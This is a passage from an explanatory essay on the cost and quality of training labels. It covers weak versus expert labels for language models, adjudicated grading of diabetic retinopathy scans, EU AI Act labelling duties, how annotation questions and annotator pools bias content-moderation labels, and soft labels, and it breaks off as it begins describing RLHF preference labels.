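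The noise formula can't explain this pattern. In one experiment on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the weak labels were 70.2% accurate. Each was worth about 0.16 of a good label under the formula, so at a tenth of the price they should have been the better buy at any budget. But GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model of the time, reached 92% accuracy with ten good labels, so weak labels could add almost nothing.

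The formula assumes that the learner starts with no relevant knowledge and that the labeller's errors are random. GPT-4o-mini already had the knowledge, so it needed very few examples. A weak model's errors are likely to follow patterns, and a stronger model that trains on enough of them can learn to repeat them.

Larger models needed fewer good labels. About 1,000 were enough to elicit most of what Llama-3 70B knew about the MMLU questions, but not always enough for the 8B version. Mallen and Belrose see this as weak evidence that the same three kinds of budget exist for models of any size, with the boundaries between them at lower amounts for larger models. The GPT-4o-mini result is hard to interpret because OpenAI's training may have made MMLU unusually easy for it.

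Two cheap additions to the method also helped. Putting two weakly labelled examples in the prompt raised accuracy at $65 from 70% to 75%. Whether those labels were right made little difference, presumably because the examples mainly showed the model what the task was. At $257, using the good labels on the questions about which the model was least certain raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, though that difference is close to the variation between runs. The team must also stop after the first stage of training to find those questions and wait for the experts to label them.

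All the tasks were standard benchmarks with two possible answers, and none needed accuracy above 99%. Mallen and Belrose say good labels might matter more above that level, because they would settle edge cases, or might matter less if the model already has a clear representation of the task. The method is meant for questions that are hard for human experts, and it is also unclear how far the results apply to those.

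A tenfold difference in price is realistic for ordinary text. In *Which Model Shall I Choose?*, Zong, Seltzer and colleagues (2023) put the suggested crowdsourcing price for classifying text at about $0.012 per 200 words. For survey answers averaging 28 words, they had GPT-3 propose labels and one of their own market researchers check them. The researcher took five and a half hours to check 3,000 answers, and each label cost $0.072. At the crowd rate, labeling an answer of that length would have cost less than $0.002, so the checked label was about 40 times as expensive, even though GPT-3 had proposed it.

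Their results also illustrate why improving label quality is the better use of a large budget. BERT, an older language model, sorted news articles into four topics with 88.9% accuracy after training on 800 labels. With 120,000 labels it reached 94.6%. At the crowd rate Zong and colleagues assumed, the larger set raises the cost from about $2 to $276 and improves accuracy by less than six percentage points. When more examples add so little, a team with money left may do better to spend it correcting the labels it has.

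Wang and colleagues also tested training on weak labels first and good labels afterwards. Their search model scored 30.6 on MRR@10 after training on the language model's labels alone. Adding a human-labelled passage to each query's group left the score almost unchanged at 30.7, but training on the machine labels first and the human labels afterwards raised it to 34.0. The test used human labels from the same dataset, which probably favoured the model that finished training on human labels. On a smaller test with both human and machine labels, the score rose only from 79.0 to 80.7.

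## Eye-scan grading and the cost of settling disagreement

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It is among the leading causes of vision loss worldwide. Screening programmes photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, usually once a year, and trained graders check the images for signs of disease. A model meant to take over this work learns from the graders' labels. Each of these labels costs far more than a crowd worker's label for a photo of a dog, and the graders often disagree.

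### When one red dot decides the grade

The usual scale has five grades: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative, in which new blood vessels grow. The line between mild and moderate matters most in screening, because a patient above it needs closer follow-up than a yearly photograph. Researchers call an eye "referable" if its retinopathy is moderate or worse, or if it shows signs of macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina.

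When a single red dot is the only abnormality in an eye scan, the grade depends on what the dot is. A microaneurysm, which is a tiny bulge in a vessel wall, makes the grade mild, and a small haemorrhage makes it moderate. A speck of dust on the camera lens can look much the same. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier studies in which kappa between graders ranged from 0.40 to 0.65.

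Macular oedema is even harder to grade, because a flat photograph doesn't show swelling. Graders look for hard exudates, which are deposits left by leaking vessels, within a set distance of the centre of the macula. The label therefore records a proxy for the condition.

### Half a million grades

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, a team based mostly at Google, trained one of the best-known models for this task. For *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016), they collected 128,175 photographs from clinics in the United States and India and paid 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees to grade them. Each photograph got between three and seven grades. The graders averaged 9,774 grades each, or about 528,000 in total. The paper doesn't report rates of pay, but at an assumed 30 seconds per grade, the work would have taken about 4,400 hours. Half the graders did about 2,000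 photographs or fewer and one did 62,508, so that person's habits had an unusually large influence on the labels.

For testing, the team used two more sets of photographs and invited the ophthalmologists who had agreed most often with their own earlier grades to grade them. Eight graded the larger set, EyePACS-1, and seven graded the other. The majority decision was the reference standard, and a tie counted as referable.

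The model gives each photograph a number between 0 and 1, and the team chooses the threshold above which a photograph counts as referable. Sensitivity is the share of referable photographs that the model flags, and specificity is the share of other photographs that it clears. At a strict threshold, sensitivity on EyePACS-1 was 90.3% and specificity was 98.1%. The model missed 66 of the 683 referable photographs and wrongly flagged 150 of the other 8,105. At a lower threshold, meant for screening, sensitivity rose to 97.5% and specificity fell to 93.4%, or about 17 misses and 535 false alarms.

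Any two of the doctors agreed on about 96% of the EyePACS-1 photographs, but most of those eyes were healthy. They agreed less on the rarer and more important photographs that the majority called referable. Average agreement on these was 77.7%, and all eight doctors agreed on fewer than a fifth of them.

Gulshan and colleagues then asked where more grades would help. The model improved as the training set grew to about 60,000 photographs, some 17,000 of them referable, but improved little after that. More grades per training photograph did not help. This fits the earlier budget arithmetic, in which labeling each example once works better when annotators are fairly accurate and examples are cheap.

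The tuning set gave the opposite result. Developers use a tuning set to compare versions of a model and choose its settings, but not to fit its parameters. When the team cut the tuning set from an average of 4.5 grades per photograph to one, the model's measured performance fell by 36%, although the model hadn't changed. The team measured specificity at 97% sensitivity, which a small share of wrong labels can lower sharply. Suppose 1,000 photographs are labelled "referable" and 50 of those labels are wrong. To reach 97%, the model must flag 970 of them, so even a perfect model has to flag 20 of the 50 healthy eyes. If those eyes look like other healthy eyes, the threshold has to drop until the model flags about 40% of all healthy eyes. In practice the mislabelled eyes are probably borderline, which reduces the effect. The team concluded that extra grading money should go to the data used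 for evaluation.

### What the majority vote missed

Gulshan and colleagues acknowledged that their model might do worse on subtle signs that most ophthalmologists overlook. A test against the majority wouldn't reveal it. Krause and colleagues, an overlapping team, therefore had three retina specialists settle their disagreements by adjudication. The procedure for the 1,958 photographs in their test set was as follows:

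1. Each specialist graded every photograph alone.
2. The team picked out the photographs on which the three grades were not all the same.
3. Each specialist looked at these again, and the three discussed them, partly in live sessions.
4. They continued until all three accepted one grade, which became the reference standard.

Of the 1,813 photographs clear enough to grade, 210 showed moderate or worse retinopathy by the final consensus. A majority vote of the same three specialists, taken before they talked, would have missed 25 of these (11.9%), including 22 that would have been graded as having no retinopathy.

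Discussion can overturn a majority because it lets people exchange evidence. A specialist who notices a faint microaneurysm that two others overlook would be outvoted, but in a discussion she can point to the spot and the others can look again. Adjudication changed the majority's grade on 113 photographs and made it more severe on 97 of them.

The table compares several graders with the consensus on moderate or worse retinopathy.

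| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Single ophthalmologists (three) | 74.9–76.4% | 97.5–99.1% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| Single retina specialists, before discussion (three) | 74.4–82.1% | 99.1–99.3% |
| Majority of the three specialists, before discussion | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| The new model | 97.1% | 92.3% |

The model missed only six of the 210 photographs, but it flagged 123 eyes that the consensus graded as mild or healthy, compared with ten for the specialists' majority. The team had deliberately set the model's thresholds low to suit screening, so the table doesn't show that the model is better than the specialists at recognizing disease. On the full five-grade scale, it agreed with the consensus about as well as a single doctor did.

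Agreement between the specialists' majority and the consensus looked excellent, with a weighted kappa of 0.91. Weighted kappa counts disagreements between distant grades as worse than those between neighbouring ones. A team that reported only the 0.91 would have had no reason to suspect that its reference standard missed one in eight of the eyes that mattered.

A retina specialist also reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 69, artifacts for 39, and confusion between microaneurysms and haemorrhages for 30. In 33 of the 39 artifact cases, the ophthalmologists had graded the eye too severely. Dust on a lens appears in the same place in successive photographs, so the errors it causes are systematic, and a model could learn to treat one clinic's dust as a sign of disease.

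The sessions improved the guideline as well as the grades. The specialists had started with different ideas of where one grade ended and the next began, and agreeing on more precise definitions resolved many disputes. They also found that some of them had been counting hard exudates within two disc diameters of the centre of the retina (the disc is where the optic nerve leaves the eye), when the protocol's limit was one. They reassessed the affected photographs in the test set, but the tuning set kept the wider definition. The developers therefore tuned the model for macular oedema to one specification and tested it against another, which may account for some of its 97 false alarms on that label.

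### Cheap grades for training, careful ones for tuning

Krause and colleagues trained on 1,665,151 photographs, about thirteen times as many as in the 2016 dataset. Having US-licensed ophthalmologists regrade them all would have been too expensive, so the team mostly used existing grades from EyePACS, the American screening network that supplied most of the images. EyePACS graders look at three photographs of an eye together and give the eye one grade, which the team copied to all three. If a haemorrhage was visible only in the photograph taken towards the nose, the other two got a label that didn't match what they showed.

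The team accepted these errors. It also had the network predict two grades for each photograph, one that an EyePACS grader would give and one that the team's own ophthalmologists would give, so that neither set of labels had to substitute for the other.

Only the tuning set had adjudicated grades. It contained 3,737 photographs, 0.22% as many as the training set. The paper describes adjudication as time-consuming but doesn't give a figure. If each grade took a minute, three specialists would need about 190 hours between them to grade the tuning set once, before any discussion, and more than 83,000 hours to grade the training set.

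The next table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for moderate or worse retinopathy. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1.

| Reference standard in the test | 2016 model | 2016 model with sharper images | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the three specialists | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
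| Consensus after adjudication | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The model's score against the consensus labels rose from 0.942 to 0.986. Krause and colleagues attribute much of this gain to the small adjudicated set, but they also changed the image resolution, the network's architecture and the amount of training data. They did not train a model that differed only in its tuning labels, so readers can't tell from the paper how much of the gain came from those labels.

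The table does support the narrower claim that better labels make improvements easier to see. The third model's AUC was 0.026 higher than the second's against the consensus labels, but only 0.008 higher against the majority labels. A team with majority labels might have dismissed the change as too small to matter.

The measured benefit of higher image resolution also depended on the labels. At the 2016 resolution of 299 by 299 pixels, a microaneurysm can be a single pixel or less, while at 779 by 779 it covers about seven. For mild or worse disease, sharper images brought a gain of only about 1% when measured against the majority labels. Measured against the consensus labels, AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984, with most of the gain reached by about 450 by 450 pixels. If graders overlook microaneurysms, a model gets no credit for finding them when it is scored against their labels.

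### Why a few thousand were enough, and for what

A tuning set of this size can be enough because developers use it only to choose a resolution, a learning rate, when to stop training and a few thresholds. Comparing two settings takes a few thousand photographs, provided their labels are correct.

Developers can also use adjudicated grades to correct for a bias in the cheaper training grades when they set the model's threshold. If the training grades are consistently too mild, the model will score diseased eyes too low, but it may still rank them above healthy eyes. Developers who set the threshold on adjudicated photographs will see that too many diseased eyes fall below it, and will lower it.

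A model that hasn't learned to recognise lesions won't work well at any threshold, and learning to recognise them takes many examples. The adjudicated tuning set had perhaps the best labels available at the time, but far too few diseased eyes to train a network on its own. It contained 672 photographs with moderate or worse retinopathy, only 69 of them proliferative, whereas the 2016 model kept improving until it had about 17,000 referable examples. The tuning photographs also all showed the same central view of the retina, while the training set included other views.

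This division of labour differs from the weak-then-good training that Mallen and Belrose tested on language models, where the good labels changed the parameters directly. Krause and colleagues left the effect of training on adjudicated labels to later work. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* gives the general advice that quality matters more than volume and that experts should adjudicate the tough cases. The eye study supports adjudicating the hard cases, but its training set gives little evidence that quality matters more than volume.

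### Whose verdict counts as correct

The three specialists who adjudicated the American photographs reviewed only those they had disagreed on, so the reference standard omits any lesion that all three overlooked. They also helped to set the standard that their first grades were judged against, which probably makes them look more accurate relative to the ophthalmologists. Another panel might draw the line between moderate and severe somewhere else, so Krause and colleagues suggest comparing panels.

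Other projects use cheaper standards, such as one expert instead of a panel. *Grading of diabetic retinopathy using a pre-segmenting deep learning classification model*, from Denmark, compared a certified human grader and a model against one expert ophthalmologist's grades for 500 eye images. But when the three specialists in the American study worked alone, each missed between 18% and 26% of the eyes with moderate or worse disease. If the Danish expert missed even half that share, the study would count some of the model's correct grades as errors.

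Records from routine screening cost a developer almost nothing, but many of the images in them have been graded only once. PHE Screening's *Diabetic eye screening software* (2016) explains that in England's programme, 90% of the images that the first grader marked as free of disease had no second grader. This is a sensible use of graders' time, since most eyes are healthy, but it meant that the programme's agreement rates left these images out. In the American study, the specialists' majority had marked as healthy 22 of the 25 referable eyes that it missed. A company that trains or tests a model on such screening records would have no second opinion on the images most likely to contain a missed lesion.

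Published accuracy figures for different products are hard to compare. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports a sensitivity of 87.2% for the first system the US regulator cleared, in 2018, and 95.5% for another cleared in 2020. The second product may be better, but the difference could also come from the patients, the threshold or the people who decided which eyes were diseased.

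### The photographs nobody could grade

Even perfect severity grades don't determine how to handle photographs too blurred or dark to grade. The main accuracy figures for EyePACS-1 in the 2016 study excluded 1,158 such photographs, nearly 12% of the set. When Gulshan and colleagues included them and counted every one as needing referral, specificity at the screening threshold dropped from 93.4% to 84.0%.

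Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and a patient could wait ten weeks for a result. In 11 clinics, Google installed a grading system that could in principle return a result within ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use the system and interviewed them. It rejected photographs below a set quality, and nurses often worked quickly in poor light. According to MIT Technology Review's article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Retinal Physician gives a range of 8% to 39% for a multisite study in Thailand.

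At first, every patient with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some had to miss work, and some had no car. Nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs, and were frustrated when the system rejected an image in which they could see no disease.

The nurses may have been right about many of those eyes, but there was a medical reason for the system to reject unclear images. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, a study of an American screening programme, reports that about half of patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease. Ungradable rates ranged from 3% to 27% among its readers, so experts disagree about "gradable" much as they do about "moderate". Developers have often taken less care over the "gradable" label. The 2016 team had quality labels for only 69,598 of its 128,175 development photographs.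 *Reproduction study using public data* set out to repeat that work, with a single researcher who was not an ophthalmologist judging the quality of every image.

Even if every photograph had been correctly labelled as gradable or not, the developers would still have needed a rule for patients whose photographs failed. That rule depends on the distance to the next clinic and the number of specialists there. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) describes how eye specialists began to review rejected photographs alongside patients' medical records and referred only the patients who seemed to need it. This spared patients unnecessary journeys, but it took up the time of specialists, whose shortage was the reason for installing the system.

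*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a Thai trial that ended in March 2020. Retina specialists checked every image after the model. Among 7,651 patients, the model was right about vision-threatening disease 94.7% of the time, measured against an adjudicated standard. The programme referred 2,412 of them, and an ungradable image or poor eyesight alone was enough for a referral.

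### What Article 10 requires

European law will soon require makers of such systems to account for their labels. Article 10 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of high-risk systems to manage their data preparation, including annotation and labelling, in a way that suits the system's purpose. They must also state what they assume the data measure, and look for biases and gaps. Training, validation and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system.

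Several faults in the eye studies would fall under these duties. A provider that used hard exudates as a sign of macular oedema would have to state that assumption. Having too few photographs taken in dim rooms would be a gap in the dataset for a product meant for clinics like those in Thailand. But Article 10 doesn't prescribe how many graders to use, or whether to settle their disagreements by voting or adjudication. A provider that trains on cheap grades and tunes on adjudicated ones could argue that its training labels are good enough for their purpose, and it is hard to predict whether an assessor would agree. The harmonised standards that are supposed to supply such detail are late.

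Their lateness is one reason the EU postponed the rules. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Article 10 and the other high-risk requirements will now apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. They may not apply in full, because the provisional deal of May 2026, summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026), included a way to limit the AI Act's requirements where medical device law already covers similar ground.

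Devices on the market before that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A maker that retrains an older eye-grading model on newly adjudicated labels will therefore need to know whether the new labels count as a significant design change.

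## How the question put to annotators changes the model

When eye specialists disagree about a red dot, there is a fact about the eye for them to find, but in content moderation there often isn't one. If a forum bans obscene comments, two careful readers may disagree about whether "damn" is obscene without either making a mistake. The label then depends on how the team words the question and whom it asks.

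### Asking about the skirt or about the rule

A company that wants a model to enforce a dress code could buy labels for facts, such as "short skirt", and have a program apply the rule. This assumes that anyone who sees a short skirt would also see a violation of a rule against short skirts. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Judging facts, judging norms*, for which they wrote four fictional rules modelled on real ones.

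| Setting | An item breaks the rule if it has any of these features |
|---|---|
| Clothes for an office or school | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance |
| Forum comments | Negative remarks about race, gender, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language |

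Each setting had 2,000 pictures or comments, chosen because at least one feature was arguably present. One group of Mechanical Turk workers said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. If a worker answered yes for any feature of an item, a program recorded a violation as that worker's label. Another group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that were their reasons. Twenty workers per group labelled each item. The paper calls the second group's verdicts normative labels.

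In all four settings, the factual questions produced more violations. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs.

Suppose a photograph shows a woman whose skirt ends just above the knee. Eleven of the 20 workers in the factual group answer yes to "short shorts or a short skirt" and no to everything else, so the program records 11 violations. In the other group, nine of 20 say that she is breaking the dress code. The groups differ by just ten percentage points, but a majority vote labels her outfit a violation only in the factual group.

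Some of the gap could come from combining three answers. A worker who wrongly says yes to each feature 5% of the time will produce a false violation about 14% of the time. But combining answers can't explain why workers who had the rule in front of them also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. Asking for the verdict after the features rather than before made no significant difference. The gap also remained when a third group answered the factual questions knowing the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school.

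Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge whether a rule has been broken. Wrongly judging that a skirt breaks a rule may harm its wearer, whereas wrongly calling it short only misdescribes it. The large gap for meals fits this hypothesis less well, because judging a plate of chips doesn't directly accuse anyone.

Answers to the two questions differed significantly for 37.8% of the meals. Among meals on which at least a fifth of the factual group disagreed with the rest, the share was 63%. Answers differed significantly for only 3.5% of the comments, the setting closest to content moderation.

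### A harsher model

Balagopalan and colleagues trained models on each kind of label, using a ResNet-50 for the pictures and ALBERT, a small language model, for the comments. They tested all the models on new items with normative labels. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items in every setting.

The accuracy loss was about as large as the loss from adding 20% to 40% label noise, or from discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. On the comments, switching from factual to normative labels raised ALBERT's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. Keeping the factual labels and moving to a larger model, BERT, raised accuracy by only 2.1 points. But the comment results varied a lot between runs, and not every statistical test found the difference significant.

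These scores treat the normative labels as correct, but a school that thought people too lenient about skirts might prefer the stricter model. Balagopalan and colleagues reply that an automated system is supposed to reproduce human judgement, and that human institutions don't usually settle the facts first and then apply the rule mechanically. Juries, for example, usually return a verdict without a separate report on the facts. That is a good reason to collect normative labels only when the aim is to copy an existing practice rather than change it.

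The labels cost about $23,800 in all, or roughly five cents per judgement. Normative judgements took longer, so the team paid slightly more for them. Factual labels save money mainly when a team reuses ones somebody else has already paid for, so Balagopalan and colleagues want dataset makers to publish the exact question they asked.

### Imposing one view or inviting many

A team also has to decide whether it wants the annotators' own opinions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call a guideline prescriptive if it tells annotators to apply one stated view, and descriptive if it invites their own. (Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" for their factual questions, and would put both of Röttger's types under it, since neither asks for a verdict on a violation.)

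Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 British annotators. They chose tweets on which three earlier annotators had split two to one over whether the tweet was hateful, so disagreement was likely.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
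| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Röttger and colleagues found that annotators given a short definition agreed with each other no more than annotators asked for their personal opinions. Agreement rose only when annotators had detailed guidelines, which take time and knowledge of the subject to write. High agreement doesn't mean the guidelines are right, and the researchers didn't train a model on the resulting labels.

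Prescriptive labels suit a social media company that has a content policy to enforce. Facebook's guidelines for moderators, leaked in 2021, ran to 300 pages. When annotators disagree under such a policy, either someone has misapplied it or the policy has a gap, and the company can correct the label or the policy. A written policy also lets outsiders see which view the labels encode and object to it.

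Descriptive labels suit a researcher who wants to know how opinions differ. Disagreement may then be the finding, so a low kappa doesn't mean the labels are bad. But the annotators have to represent some population, as in a survey, and that takes dozens or hundreds of people per post. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite asked 641 people about toxic language in only 15 posts.

They warn against datasets that do neither, because nobody can tell whether such labels reflect a policy or a mixture of opinions. Two of the 11 abusive-language datasets they reviewed did not clearly fit either type. One of the two was the collection from which they had drawn their own 200 tweets.

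For prescriptive labels, *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guidelines they relied on for each example, information that most projects don't keep. When a rule changes, these records would narrow the search for outdated labels further than the version numbers in DARS.

### Dialect and the choice of annotators

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found a systematic error in the same collection of tweets. Annotators were more likely to label a tweet as toxic if it contained features of African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. Some of its everyday phrases sound rude to people who don't speak it. Perspective, a public tool that scores text for toxicity, gave "I saw him yesterday" 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless.

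Sap and colleagues studied two widely used datasets, one of about 25,000 tweets with at least three votes each and one of about 100,000 with five. A program estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller set and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one. These correlations alone don't prove that the labels were wrong, because the makers of the smaller set found their tweets by searching for terms on a list of hate speech, and Sap and colleagues assumed that neither dialect is more toxic on average.

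They then trained a classifier on each dataset. Among tweets that the crowd had not labelled offensive, the classifier trained on the smaller set flagged 46.3% in African American English and 9.0% in what the paper calls White-aligned English. The classifier trained on the larger set wrongly labelled 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive, respectively. These rates treat the crowd's labels as correct, so the classifiers were even more likely than the annotators to flag tweets in African American English.

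The strongest evidence against the labels comes from an experiment that changed only the instructions. Separate groups of workers rated 1,351 tweets, and each group gave five ratings per tweet. Workers given no hint about dialect marked tweets in African American English as possibly offensive to someone in 42.5% of ratings. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions identified the dialect, and to 30.1% when workers were also asked to consider the author's likely race. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have answered more mildly to avoid seeming prejudiced. But many of the original "offensive" labels evidently depended on annotators not knowing, or not thinking about, who was speaking.

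When most annotators in a pool share a misreading, paying for more votes from that pool makes the wrong label more likely. Suppose 60% of them misread a harmless phrase as offensive. A single vote gives the wrong label 60% of the time, a majority of five gives it 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 gives it about 85% of the time. Better instructions or different annotators could reduce the share who misread the phrase.

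If nobody chooses the annotators deliberately, the pool can have an unusual makeup. *Quality aspects of annotated data* (Beck, 2023) reports that 48% of the people who labelled the larger set of English tweets lived in Venezuela. In an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues, people whose first language wasn't English labelled significantly fewer tweets as hateful. Another study in the review found that conservative annotators were more likely to label African American English as toxic and less likely to flag racist language.

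Recruiting by demographic group is not a complete remedy either. The studies Beck reviewed reached different conclusions about whether annotators' race or gender matters, perhaps because it matters only for some tasks. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which examines slurs reclaimed by the groups they target, argues that opinions within a group vary too much for a simple division into insiders and outsiders.

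Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, still recommend that members of a targeted community review posts about it. They acknowledge that these reviewers would be reading abuse aimed at themselves, and call for proper pay, voluntary participation and mental-health support, which add to the cost of each label.

### Noise to remove or information to keep

Suppose a team has asked a sensible question of a suitable pool, and 12 of 20 annotators say that a comment breaks the rule. It can train on the majority answer, "violation", or on the 60:40 split, which researchers call a soft label. If the model gives "violation" a probability q, the usual measure of error for the soft label is

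loss = −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

This loss is lowest at q = 0.6, so training moves the model towards the annotators' split. With the majority label, the loss is −log q, which is lowest at q = 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) also describes drawing one vote at random for each example on each pass through the data, which on average gives the same target as the annotators' split.

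The best argument for voting is that a platform has one policy and must either remove the comment or leave it up. If the eight dissenters misapplied the policy, a soft label teaches the model to misapply it 40% of the time. Röttger's figures support this view. Agreement was about 20 points higher among annotators with detailed guidelines, so a better specification could remove much of the disagreement among those without them.

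Muhumuza and colleagues provide evidence that preserving disagreement among annotators may not improve accuracy. They used HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts. Three workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on nearly half the posts. The researchers trained BERT in three ways. One version had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged these outputs to get an answer.

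| Training method | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on split posts | Average confidence in wrong answers at the hate/offensive boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 65% |
| One output per annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% | 50% |

Neither alternative improved accuracy on the split posts. But accuracy was measured against a single label per post, so a model gains nothing by matching a divided vote. The lower confidence in wrong answers is an improvement supporters of soft labels would want, since a platform could send uncertain cases to a person. Averaging the separate outputs also removes much of the minority opinion they were meant to preserve.

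Muhumuza and colleagues don't conclude that voting is right. The workers had also highlighted the words behind their choices. In 58% of the pairs in which one worker chose "hate speech" and the other "offensive", both had highlighted at least half of the words that either had highlighted. They seem to have based their choices on the same words but disagreed about where offensive language becomes hate speech. With only three votes per post, the researchers can't rule out labelling mistakes, but they recommend changing the question, for example to a five-point scale of harm, instead of changing the training. They suspect that preference labels for chatbots have a similar problem, but did not test this.

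The case for soft labels is stronger when no policy determines the answer. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that models should then be trained on the spread of opinion, and that a majority vote presents a contested answer as certain. They compared soft and majority labels on three datasets: sentence pairs like those in SNLI, texts rated for politeness, and photographs that people find hard to classify. Soft labels raised accuracy on the sentence pairs from 51.8% to 55.3% and made no significant difference on the other two. On all three, they also brought the models' answers closer to the annotators' split. The paper reports an average reduction of 32% in this distance (KL divergence), but its results table gives an average of about 20%, and a 32% reduction only for the photographs.

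*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates two possible reasons for such gains. New annotators may correct the majority label, or the spread of their answers may itself help. On a set of ambiguous images, training on the spread raised accuracy by 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points over training on the corrected majority label. The gain was smaller on ordinary handwritten digits, where people seldom disagree.

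Some researchers try to predict how each annotator would answer. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 15 teams predicted either the split of opinion or individual labels. On a set of sentence pairs that the same four people had labelled and explained, the best system's error rate for individual labels was 12.4%, compared with 34.5% for always giving the most common answer. On a collection of possibly ironic replies with 506 annotators, the best system's error rate was 28.9%, compared with 31.6% for the simple method, and no other team clearly beat that method. For the language models in the competition, examples of a person's earlier labels helped much more than age, gender or nationality. All the annotators in the test had also appeared in training, so the competition didn't measure how well the systems would predict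 the labels of new annotators.

These models may also be least accurate for dissenters. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) finds that prediction errors are larger for annotators who disagree more with their peers. The effect is modest, but these are the annotators whose views a majority vote would have discarded.

On this evidence, a platform that enforces its own policy should improve its guidelines first, then settle the remaining disputes by vote or adjudication. It should still keep the individual votes, since they cost almost nothing to store and show where the policy is vague. For questions such as whether a remark is polite, training on the spread of votes looks better. Neither approach fixes a badly chosen question. Balagopalan and colleagues trained their models on all 20 individual votes per item rather than on the majority vote, and the models trained on factual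 labels were still too harsh.

### Paying for the spread

At five cents per judgement, three votes on each of 10,000 comments cost $1,500, and 20 votes on each cost $10,000. Three votes give a poor estimate of how divided opinion is. If the population splits 60:40, all three annotators will agree 28% of the time. With 20 votes, the estimated share is typically off by about 11 percentage points, and with 100 votes by about five.

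Training may not need such precise estimates for every comment, because errors in the individual splits partly cancel out over a large dataset. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that collecting multiple labels costs more, but their politeness data averaged only 6.7 labels per text and still brought the model closer to the annotators. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) reports that in simulations of image annotation, measured consensus rose more slowly after about six to eight annotators. When the simulated annotators belonged to two sizeable groups with different conventions, consensus stayed lower even with more annotators.

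Testing seems to need more votes per item, as it did with the eye scans. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) calculated how many annotators each item needs for a reliable comparison of models. By one measure of error, allowing for each annotator's habits raised the best number from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset and from 40 to 100 on DICES, a set of conversations rated for safety.

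A team could save money by buying extra votes only for contested items. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests using models to predict which items these are, and the predictions correlated moderately with the actual variation in ratings. The models often underestimated the variation on items where annotators took opposing sides, so a team that relied on them would buy too few votes for some of its most disputed items.

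## Preference labels for language models

A preference label records a person's judgement that one answer is better than another. Developers collect these labels when a request has no single right answer. A moderator who reads a comment chooses between violation and no violation, but if someone asks a chatbot for a polite email declining a dinner invitation, thousands of different emails would do. Most people who see two drafts side by side can still say which one they would rather send.

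Annotators can also write good answers for the model to imitate, and many developers use both these and comparisons. Comparing answers usually takes less time than writing one, and people can recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written. Comparisons can also be more consistent than grades, because two annotators who would pick the same draft may give it different scores, such as six and four out of seven.

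### From comparisons to a score

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works as follows:

1. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, such as the request for the email.
2. Annotators choose the better of two answers, or rank all of them.
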